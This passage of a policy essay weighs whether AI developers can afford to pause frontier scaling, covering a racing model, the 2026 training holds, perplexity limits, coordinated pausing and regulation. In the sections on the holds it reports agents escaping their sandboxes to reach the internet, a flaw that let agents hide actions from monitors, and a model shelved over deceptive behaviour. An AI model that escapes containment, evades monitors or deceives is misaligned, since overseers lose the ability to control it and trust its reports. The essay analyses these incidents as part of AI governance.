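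### More teams and more information

If the teams don't know anybody's capability, including their own, each has to choose its precautions blindly. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *h* raises its chance of winning by *h*/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting another team win. But it also adds *h* to the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when:

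*s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*

*s* = μ/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when μ is 1. At that value, the most capable possible team is ahead of the least capable by exactly as much as complete safety would set a team back.

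| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

At either level of enmity, five teams are more dangerous than two in every column. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting corners, and the gap between the best two tends to be smaller. But adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than the speed gained by taking risks and each team knows only its own capability. A team that knows it is strong then sees little need to cut corners, and with more teams the winner is more likely to be a strong one. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ raised to 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7%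 to 4.0%.

The model's more surprising result is that information about capability makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows every team's capability, two teams that are nearly level take almost no precautions. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team knows that it has to take risks to win. A team that knows nothing about capability, even its own, has no such reason to be reckless. This counts against asking developers to publish more about their progress, since rivals can use figures like METR's to judge how fast they have to move. But the model covers only information about capability. A company that learned that its rivals were being careful would have less reason to hurry, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also get in the way of trust.

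The percentages aren't forecasts. Nobody has measured the enmity between Anthropic and OpenAI, and each team in the model chooses its precautions once, without seeing how the others respond. More important for a gate, every extra week of precautions in the model makes the AI a little safer, and complete safety always requires a known amount of precaution. A stop that waits for a discovery might instead bring no extra safety for three years and then a great deal at once. If Larch spent its three-month lead on interpretability research, it would most likely lose the lead without reaching the milestone.

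### The holds of 2026

Developers had little experience of stopping until this year. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, the Axios report *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* said this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of concerns about cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back several times, and each time the company itself judged whether it could continue.

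| Hold | What stopped | Stated condition | Length | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Better security and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Delays to research and to Astra, with no sum given |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | 11 days, until 1 October | None published |
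| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A release planned for October | None, because OpenAI dropped this version | Permanent | A lost product launch |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | At least six weeks, until January | More than 100 further staff moved, and part of its lead |

OpenAI had paused internal use of one model before August. In a July post, OpenAI described a system that could pursue a goal for a long time and often looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the isolated environment it was supposed to stay in. Earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user.

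The August hold came after the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped frontier models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI says the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but does not give a figure. Smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and OpenAI used some of them to look for the evidence of alignment it wanted.

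OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that new safety and security requirements were in place by then. OpenAI had written those requirements and decided for itself that it had met them. It reported that Astra behaved better in tests, but did not name a result that the restart had depended on. It released Astra six days after the restart. OpenAI says it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, so customers did wait, though outsiders can't tell how long.

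### Has the September pause ended?

OpenAI has paused work on its most capable models, though the public found out three weeks late. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for those models. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

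OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. After repairs, the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It didn't announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was continuing.

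The exercise seems to have been useful, because it found real weaknesses and OpenAI fixed them before resuming. But OpenAI judged the fixes itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

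OpenAI's pause was about containment, an engineering problem on which a company can make visible progress within days. OpenAI did not have to show that it understood why the agent had tried to reach the chatbot.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and had a developer conference coming up, so it probably lost some publicity and sales by not releasing it.

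This is better evidence of restraint than the pauses in one respect, because OpenAI gave up a finished product over its behaviour rather than over a flaw in a security system. But OpenAI planned to keep training the same base model, so it did not stop making models more capable. The September pause also did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra, and customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic had earlier held a model back for longer. The blog Tech Trenches reports that, according to Amodei, Anthropic withheld Mythos from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months is a long time when rivals are only a few months behind, but Anthropic was still one of the leading developers afterwards. This is probably the best example of a company giving up some of its lead for the sake of caution. But withholding a model from customers sets a developer back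 less than not training it, since the developer can still learn from the model and may be able to use it in its own work.

### Anthropic's delay and its shareholders

Anthropic's current delay goes further than the others because it puts off pretraining. Amodei says that no incident prompted it and that the company "will extend the delay" if its safety and security work has not gone far enough by January. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while it tests them.

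Anthropic had told investors about the delay before Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches quotes the share prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, in which the company said it had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights against theft. The passage was among the risk factors, where Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

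Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. On 30 November, the day of the essay, they rose 15.9% to $106.45. The rise doesn't prove that investors reward caution. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds that track them had to buy. The prospectus had also already disclosed the delay. The rise suggests only that investors weren't very worried about losing six weeks. They might react differently to a company that said it did not know when it would train another model.

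Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins, so the only evidence for the delay comes from the company. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right. Outside evaluators working inside the company could in principle confirm the dates, but they would find it harder to confirm the reason. Training runs also slip because chips arrive late or the data isn't ready, and a company could describe such a slip as caution.

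The delay was easier for Anthropic because it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, and could sell those models in the meantime.

### Why short holds say little about an open-ended stop

These holds refute the strongest version of the critics' argument, that competition makes any waiting impossible. OpenAI stopped work on its best models twice in a few months and remained among the leaders. But an 11-day pause uses about an eighth of a three-month lead, and a six-week delay uses about half. No developer has yet tested waiting after its lead is gone, which is the situation the argument from rivalry is about.

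The cost of waiting also doesn't grow in a straight line. Suppose Larch loses 5% of its remaining revenue every month it waits. After six weeks it would have 93% left, a loss that might not show in its accounts. After a year it would have 54%, and after four years about 9%. Real customers would probably leave more slowly at first, because switching is a nuisance, and then faster once Larch's models were obviously out of date. Staff and investors may do the same. Losses in the first six weeks would therefore be a poor guide to losses in the fourth year.

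The companies also held back when they had specific problems to fix, such as the security holes OpenAI repaired in September. If Larch had paused to wait for its interpretability milestone, it would have had about a 1% chance of reaching it within 11 days and about a 4% chance within six weeks. A good record of finishing security work quickly is weak evidence of how a company would behave after two years without a result.

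A company that judges its own hold can also end it when waiting becomes uncomfortable. OpenAI was satisfied after 11 days, but nobody knows whether it would have waited months if its agents had kept escaping, or decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. OpenAI has promised to respond to unacceptable safety risks, "including by slowing or stopping our development", but it decides which risks are unacceptable. In September it wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on responsibly "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*). It resumed frontier training within days of that warning becoming news.

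Rivals also had little time to take advantage of the holds. In 11 days, a competitor can't build a data centre or persuade many of OpenAI's customers to leave. In a stop with no known end, rivals could hire Larch's bored pretraining staff, sign its largest customers to long contracts and use their growing lead to raise money. Larch would look weaker every month, which would encourage more people to leave.

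Anthropic's promise to extend its delay could provide a better test. If Anthropic is unhappy with its progress and extends the delay in January and again in March, it will start to use up its whole lead without knowing when the work will be finished. If it begins training in January, the work may have gone well or the company may have settled for less than it wanted, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

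### How much of its lead can a leader spend?

Some people who want developers to show restraint think a pause can be useful even if rivals can catch up. A developer that is three months ahead can wait six weeks and still be ahead. Even if it waits four months, it may not fall behind immediately, because rivals have to notice the opportunity and finish their own models. A leader therefore has time for some safety work that a company in fifth place doesn't.

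This supports a limited stop better than an open-ended one. Larch can use its lead only once unless it pulls ahead again, so it would do best to use it for work that is likely to be finished in time, such as securing its weights, and when the extra weeks matter most. If Larch uses up its lead on Larch 5, it will have none left when it builds a much more dangerous model. But saving the lead is risky too, because a rival may make a discovery that wipes it out. Anthropic's promise to wait applies only while it has a lead.

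Zvi adds that a developer doesn't have to be first to set an example, and Amodei himself says that good practice spreads even from a company that isn't leading, though with less force. If so, a company that dropped from first place to second would keep some of its influence. That answers part of the critics' case, but a company that waited four years would fall much further than second place.

### Can restraint spread?

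Amodei answers the critics with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others adopt it because recruits, customers and journalists start to ask for it. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. Later that month, an accord between the White House and several AI companies recommended similar steps.

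That is a real case of copying, and it happened within weeks. But giving evaluators access burdens a developer far less than stopping does. Zvi also reports that neither company has given the full access it promised, because both want to protect trade secrets and find the arrangement expensive and annoying. If companies weaken a promise that demands this little, they will probably weaken a more demanding one further.

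Copying a stop would take more trust. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Zvi suggested that Anthropic return the favour by holding back new Opus and Mythos models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else plausibly caught up. He did not want Anthropic to announce this, because competition law makes agreements between rivals risky. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It may have thought that a rival had caught up, or it may never have considered the suggestion. If a company holds back in private, its rivals can't tell that it is being generous, so they have nothing to copy. Later that month Anthropic announced its own delay, but there is no evidence that OpenAI's example was the reason.

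*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a developer's or a country's own interest, because speed leaves less time for caution and for society to adapt, the prize for winning may be smaller than it looks, and one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. This challenges the premise of the critics' argument, since people who favour racing usually see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

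If that is right, waiting first could do some good. Suppose two developers, Larch and Alder, would each rather wait together than win a reckless race. Each will then wait as long as it expects the other to, and race only out of fear that the other won't wait. If Larch waits first, Alder has less reason for that fear. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alder would use the time to overtake Larch. The two views therefore disagree mostly about how bad it would be to win a reckless race. Someone who thinks the winner would face a 50% chance of catastrophe has little reason to want to win, while someone who puts it at 1% may want very much to win. And if Larch and Alder disagree about the risk, as AI developers do, Larch's example won't influence Alder much.

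### Staff, customers and reputation

Caution might also help a developer recruit, which could offset some of the staff it loses by stopping. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Zvi likes the idea but worries that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Nobody outside the company has counted how many would have joined anyway.

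Even if Amodei is right about recruitment, his recruits joined a company that was training some of the best models in the world. Some researchers would still work at a company that had stopped scaling, particularly if they wanted to do interpretability research, and a long stop might be a good time to hire them. But engineers who like building large models would have less to do. Larch could end up with a better safety team and a much smaller company. Its smaller size would matter more if its safety work needed a lot of computing power that sales had been paying for than if it needed only people and existing models.

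Customers have their own reasons to value caution. A business that lets an agent handle its email or code doesn't want one that hides what it did or acts without permission, so OpenAI may have gained some trust by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers have much less reason to pay for a company's decision not to train its next model, because everyone benefits from that decision, including people who buy from Alder. Customers may admire Larch for waiting and still buy the better product.

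A company that fell years behind could continue its safety research, and its rivals might adopt what it discovered. But its own models would become less and less like the ones it was worried about. To study those models, it would have to ask its rivals for access to the models' internals.

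## Could shared limits or a joint project make waiting affordable?

A developer that waits alone loses customers, staff and influence to rivals that carry on. It would lose much less if those rivals had to stop at the same point. In November 2026, people at two leading developers published proposals for shared rules. On the 22nd, Jakub Pachocki suggested in a post for OpenAI that developers agree on common limits on how capable their models may become. On the 30th, Amodei asked Congress to let an agency block models whose safety lags behind their capabilities.

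### A limit on how well a model predicts

Common limits need a common measure, and Pachocki proposes log-perplexity. A tester runs the model on text or code kept out of its training and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The score is the average error:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the token that came next)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 90%, 60%, 50% and 10% to the correct token at four places in a program. The errors are 0.11, 0.51, 0.69 and 2.30, and the average is 0.90, about the same as GPT-4's score. If better training raises the last probability from 10% to 20%, the average falls to 0.73. A model can therefore improve its score a lot by becoming less wrong where it did worst.

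The table gives the values OpenAI reports. The last column shows the probability that would produce the same score if the model gave it to every correct token. OpenAI doesn't state which logarithm base it uses, so this column is calculated with natural logarithms, which are standard in machine learning.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability for each correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
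| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Window in which Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

Small differences multiply over a long passage. Over 100 tokens, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the actual text about 3.3 million times as probable. OpenAI measures this on its own internal code because it relies most on that number when judging its pretraining progress.

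Pachocki doesn't know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to attack the safety cases for them, before anyone uses one. He also wants developers to promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. A limit of 0.70 would fit his argument, but he doesn't set a first limit or a date. His proposal offers a way to measure when developers should stop and one example of what would let them continue, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Developers would still have to choose the numbers and the judge, and decide what to do if no successor is found.

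### Is log-perplexity a good basis for a limit?

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses. Developers use different test sets and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also misses advances made outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable.

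The unknown floor makes it hard to space a series of limits. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the remaining removable error. If the floor is 0.40, the same step removes only 17%. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger leaps. Developers would have to bring the limits closer together over time without knowing how quickly.

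The third weakness is probably the most serious. Zvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's score, they could have built something close to GPT-5.2 without crossing it. They would have had to rely mostly on Pachocki's "other measurements" in those years. Pretraining has since begun improving quickly again, which makes the proposal more useful now than it would have been then.

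Comparing companies' models is hard partly because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose Larch's model divides a 400-byte file into 100 tokens with an average error of 0.8 per token, while Alder's divides it into 80 longer tokens with an average error of 1.0. The total error is 80 in both cases, so the two models predict the file equally well, even though Larch's has the lower error per token. Dividing the total error by bytes instead of tokens gives both models the same score. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested such a measure when he reported that his company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set. That figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft uses the same tokens, and it puts the model roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

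But Microsoft had special access to OpenAI's test set. OpenAI is unlikely to give its internal code to every competitor, and a test set that many companies hold could end up in their training data, which would raise their scores without improving their models. An outside body would probably have to write a new test set and keep it secret.

Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Zvi doubts this, but says OpenAI admits it had little test data. Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Nobody can therefore say which score is dangerous, so a limit would need a wide margin.

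### What a common limit would cost the leader

Suppose all developers accept a limit of 0.70 and Larch reaches it a year before Alder. Larch must stop there, while Alder may continue until it reaches 0.70 too. Larch could lose its whole lead in pretraining, but it couldn't fall behind. If Larch stopped alone, Alder could overtake it and keep pulling ahead, so a shared limit makes a long wait far less risky for whoever is in the lead.

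Both companies would have reasons to misjudge the milestone. Alder would want the limit to last until it has caught up, while Larch would want it to end sooner. If the limit lasts long enough, the companies will be level when it ends. In the racing model of Armstrong and his colleagues, two teams that know they are nearly level take almost no precautions, so the next limit has to be in place before the old one ends. Pachocki hopes for successive limits, but someone would have to negotiate each one while the companies were preparing to race.

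Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November. They complain that OpenAI often makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. They call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and think the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor the models.

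Altman and Brockman also go further than Pachocki. They write that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Reaching an alignment milestone might therefore not be enough to permit more scaling. Someone would also have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be, which they leave to society. The statement gives no number either. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

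The statement says that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. The commitment is strong as written, but the statement names no test result that would make OpenAI stop.

### Waiting for a date and waiting for evidence

Amodei would put the rules into law, which would bind every American frontier developer whether or not it agreed. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises his five principles.

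| Principle | What the law would require | When a stop would end |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a developer trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release | No stop |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or a licensed outsider | When the authorities lift a block they imposed because of unacceptable risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's for independent evaluators | No stop |
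| Waiting period | No use of a much more capable model to improve its successors for about 60 to 90 days | On a set date, which the agency could put back |
| Pacing | Safety and security that match the model's capabilities | When the model meets the standard |

For a gate, the most important difference between the last two rows is whether a developer can plan around the wait. Suppose Larch finishes training Larch 6 on 1 March. Under a 90-day waiting period, Larch may start using it to help build Larch 7 on 30 May, even if evaluators have learned nothing useful by then, unless the agency extends the wait. Under the pacing principle, the agency could block Larch 6 until it met the standard, which might take a week or ten years.

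The waiting period would also cost less than it seems to, because Larch could go on using its older model for research. If the older model does the work at a fraction *f* of the new one's speed, the delay to the next model is:

delay = waiting period × (1 − *f*)

A 90-day wait delays Larch 7 by about 23 days if the older model is three quarters as fast as the new one, and by about 68 days if it is only a quarter as fast. The rule therefore slows a developer most when its new model is a big improvement, which is when people most need time to study it. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary 14-day version. Ordinary testing would probably take up most of that time, so the trial will show whether the rule is workable more than whether it improves safety.

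The pacing principle comes much closer to making scaling wait for a milestone. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary otherwise hostile to him, Amodei prefers blocking models to capping computing power. He suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, set the thresholds and safety requirements, and he would let it block even a model that posed no imminent risk.

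Anthropic had asked for less only weeks earlier. Its confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would have blocked models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The pacing principle is a better rule for models that nobody understands, because it requires the developer to show that its safety work has kept up, rather than requiring someone to show that a model threatens a disaster.

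A block could be short if the agency asked for better protection against theft, but open-ended if it asked for proof that a model has no hidden aims. Amodei's outline lets the agency decide what to ask for, so a law based on it could lead to an open-ended stop that Congress never voted on.

Some critics want that vote. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, and that safety experts think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, prefers a narrower if-then rule. Analysts would set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks, and a company that crossed one would face incentives to move its resources away from that research. This rule would be much less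 of a burden if the danger never appeared, but the incentives would work only if they were worth more to the company than continuing the research.

### An agreement to stop together

Developers could also promise each other to pause if any one of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes such a scheme. The developer whose model failed would stop training and releasing it and similar models, restrict access to similar models already on sale, and stop publishing related research. The other developers would be told about the failure and do the same. Developers would resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett think should perhaps be harder to meet than the test that started the pause.

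The scheme protects a developer that tests honestly. If Larch finds that its new model can attack power stations and stops alone, Alder gains from Larch's honesty. If Alder must stop too, Larch has less reason to avoid the test. Both would still have to agree which of Alder's models are similar to the dangerous one, and Alaga and Schuett leave that question open.

They describe four versions.

| Version | What binds rivals | Who checks that they have stopped | Who decides when they resume |
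|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Agreements with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | A law, with fines | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor may offer the best balance between what would help society and what developers might accept. They are sceptical that companies would sign a binding contract with each other, though they cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreeing with that statement did not commit anyone to pausing, so the survey is weak evidence of what a company would sign.

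None of the versions has a maximum length. But Alaga and Schuett seem to expect pauses of manageable length, since they describe interpretability research as very time-consuming and not yet practical during a pause. Companies would have more reason to break a contract during a longer pause. Suppose Larch and Alder each owe a $6 billion penalty for resuming early, and a company that resumes alone earns an extra $500 million for every month that the other stays stopped. Breaking the agreement would bring in $3 billion if they expect the pause to last six more months, which is less than the penalty, but $12 billion if they expect it to last two more years.

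In the earlier waiting example, the expected remaining wait grew with every fruitless year, so a fixed penalty would deter the companies less and less. A penalty that rose each month would work better, but Alaga and Schuett point out that the law in many places can't easily force a company to keep a promise to wait, so the company can pay the fine and carry on training.

### Can the evaluators act as judges?

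All of these rules require someone who can see what a developer is doing. In September Amodei called embedding evaluators inside AI companies the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and the finished model. He compared them to supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

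An evaluator who works with several companies could also tell each of them whether the others had stopped, which is the information Altman and Brockman say they lack. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought that only ARC Evals, now called METR, could serve as a mutual auditor. By November 2026 METR had seen Anthropic's unredacted risk report and signed an agreement with OpenAI. It is closer than anyone else to being the auditor Alaga and Schuett imagined, but neither company has promised to stop training when METR objects or to wait for its permission to resume.

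The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework with the same weakness. The framework would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release, but CAISI couldn't block the release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Suppose CAISI had the staff to evaluate ten models a year and developers finished fifteen. A third would be released without a completed evaluation, and developers could increase that share by releasing models more often. If instead no model could be released until its evaluation was complete, developers would have a reason to support a larger budget for the agency.

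It also matters who chooses the evaluator, because developers would tend to favour whoever passed models most easily. Anthropic's June framework for regulation addresses this with a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies, and it requires at least one with no financial ties to the developer, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An open-ended stop would make this even more important, since a company that had waited three years would have a strong incentive to choose an evaluator who thought finding seven hidden aims out of ten was enough.

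### One project instead of several

The leading developers could instead stop competing and build frontier models together. Since 2018, OpenAI's charter has included a narrower commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Others have proposed an international body with the exclusive right to build advanced AI, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium that Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis described in 2023.

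Neither idea by itself makes scaling wait for safety. OpenAI's promise takes effect when the other project is close enough to success, and an exclusive right to build advanced AI doesn't settle when its holder may build the next model. A joint project could race ahead just as its members would have, with more computing power. It would need its own gate, with a release condition such as Larch's test with hidden aims or the monitoring milestone that Pachocki wants. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* comes closer to combining a joint project with a gate. It refers to the group's AI 2040: Plan A, which proposes an international effort to deliberately control when anyone develops AI above a given level.

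A joint project could wait at a gate much longer than a single company could. In the earlier example, lost sales made Larch want to stop waiting after eight months, when four years would have been best for the world. In a joint project, it couldn't lose sales to the other members, so it might wait the full four years. Its safety researchers could also study every member's models from the inside, which they can't do today without a rival's permission. And the members would need only one frontier training run between them, which would free computers for safety research.

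Everyone outside the joint project would still lose a lot from waiting. Patients lose little when Larch stops alone, because Alder still sells better models, but when everyone stops, no better model exists. A joint stop removes much more danger than a lone one, but it also delays the benefits for the whole world. People who put the danger at 1% would have good reason to object to a joint stop, even if they hadn't minded Larch stopping alone.

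Developers outside the project would limit how long it could usefully wait. In the example, the milestone cut the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If a quarter of that danger would come from outsiders, waiting for the milestone can remove only 7.5 points, and the longest worthwhile wait falls from four years to eighteen months. If outsiders account for 40%, no wait is worthwhile. So a project that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but no Chinese developer might be justified in waiting one year but not five.

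Members might also leave. If each of five members has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, and they decide independently, the project has a 36% chance of keeping all five for four years. In practice the decisions would be linked, because a member that left would become a rival and make the others more likely to leave. The founders could make leaving harder by pooling ownership of the chips and model weights, so that a company that left would take only its staff. But pooling would also make companies less willing to join.

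The hardest problem might be finding an honest judge. When developers compete, Alder's researchers have good reason to look for flaws in Larch's safety case. In a joint project, researchers from both would want the same training run to go ahead, and nearly everyone qualified to assess the evidence might work there. Governments that had paid for the project would want results too. The members could fix the release condition in advance, give the decision to people whose pay doesn't depend on it, and publish any dissent. These precautions would help for a while, but after several years without success the members could vote to change the rules.

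They would also have to control how much they scaled up once the milestone was met. If five developers with equal computing power pooled their chips and used half of them for one run, that run would have two and a half times the computing power any of them had alone. A joint project therefore needs a limit on the size of each new model at least as much as a single company does.

### Would competition law allow it?

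An agreement between rivals to hold back products looks like a cartel. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers that agreed to stop training would be making a similar argument.

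Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Alaga and Schuett expect that companies could avoid the legal difficulty by each signing a separate agreement with a third party, though they stress that they are not competition lawyers. This may not work, because courts have sometimes treated matching agreements with one middleman as a conspiracy between the rivals. Alaga and Schuett also point out that other industries have received exemptions for matters of public importance.

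Competition law is a serious obstacle to private agreements but a small one if the government requires developers to stop, because a company that obeys a regulator isn't colluding with its competitors. Pachocki's first step, publishing perplexity scores, is less legally risky than his second, agreeing on a limit, so it could go ahead alone. A full merger of the leading developers would need approval from the competition authorities, and a government that wanted a joint project would probably have to create it by statute.

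### Would the US government support a stop?

At present the White House doesn't want one. President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei welcomed the voluntary accord the White House reached with AI companies in September, but argued that the public would be in danger if even one company broke its promises.

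Congress may be more willing. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats take control of both chambers in January and their leaders want a bill. Blocking models had some support even before the election. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would have let the government do this and would also have overridden state AI laws. Amodei opposes overriding state laws and wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Zvi quotes him on this and agrees.

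Trump could veto any bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Repeal by a later Congress would be a harder political test for an open-ended stop than a veto. A law that blocks particular models might last longer than a general stop, because each block would affect one or two companies and rest on specific evidence. That is a reason to prefer Amodei's fifth principle to a moratorium, even for someone who expects the blocks to last for years.

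### Can anyone check what China does?

Hot Air raises the usual objection that Chinese laboratories would ignore any American limit and would never let Western auditors in. It cites an index on which the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra. If that index is a fair guide, the American lead is shorter than the six to 12 months Amodei estimates, but one index is weak evidence.

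Amodei's reply is to slow China down too. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off China's remote access to data centres and protect models from theft and copying. He supports three bills to do this, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that lawmakers are trying to add them to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026.

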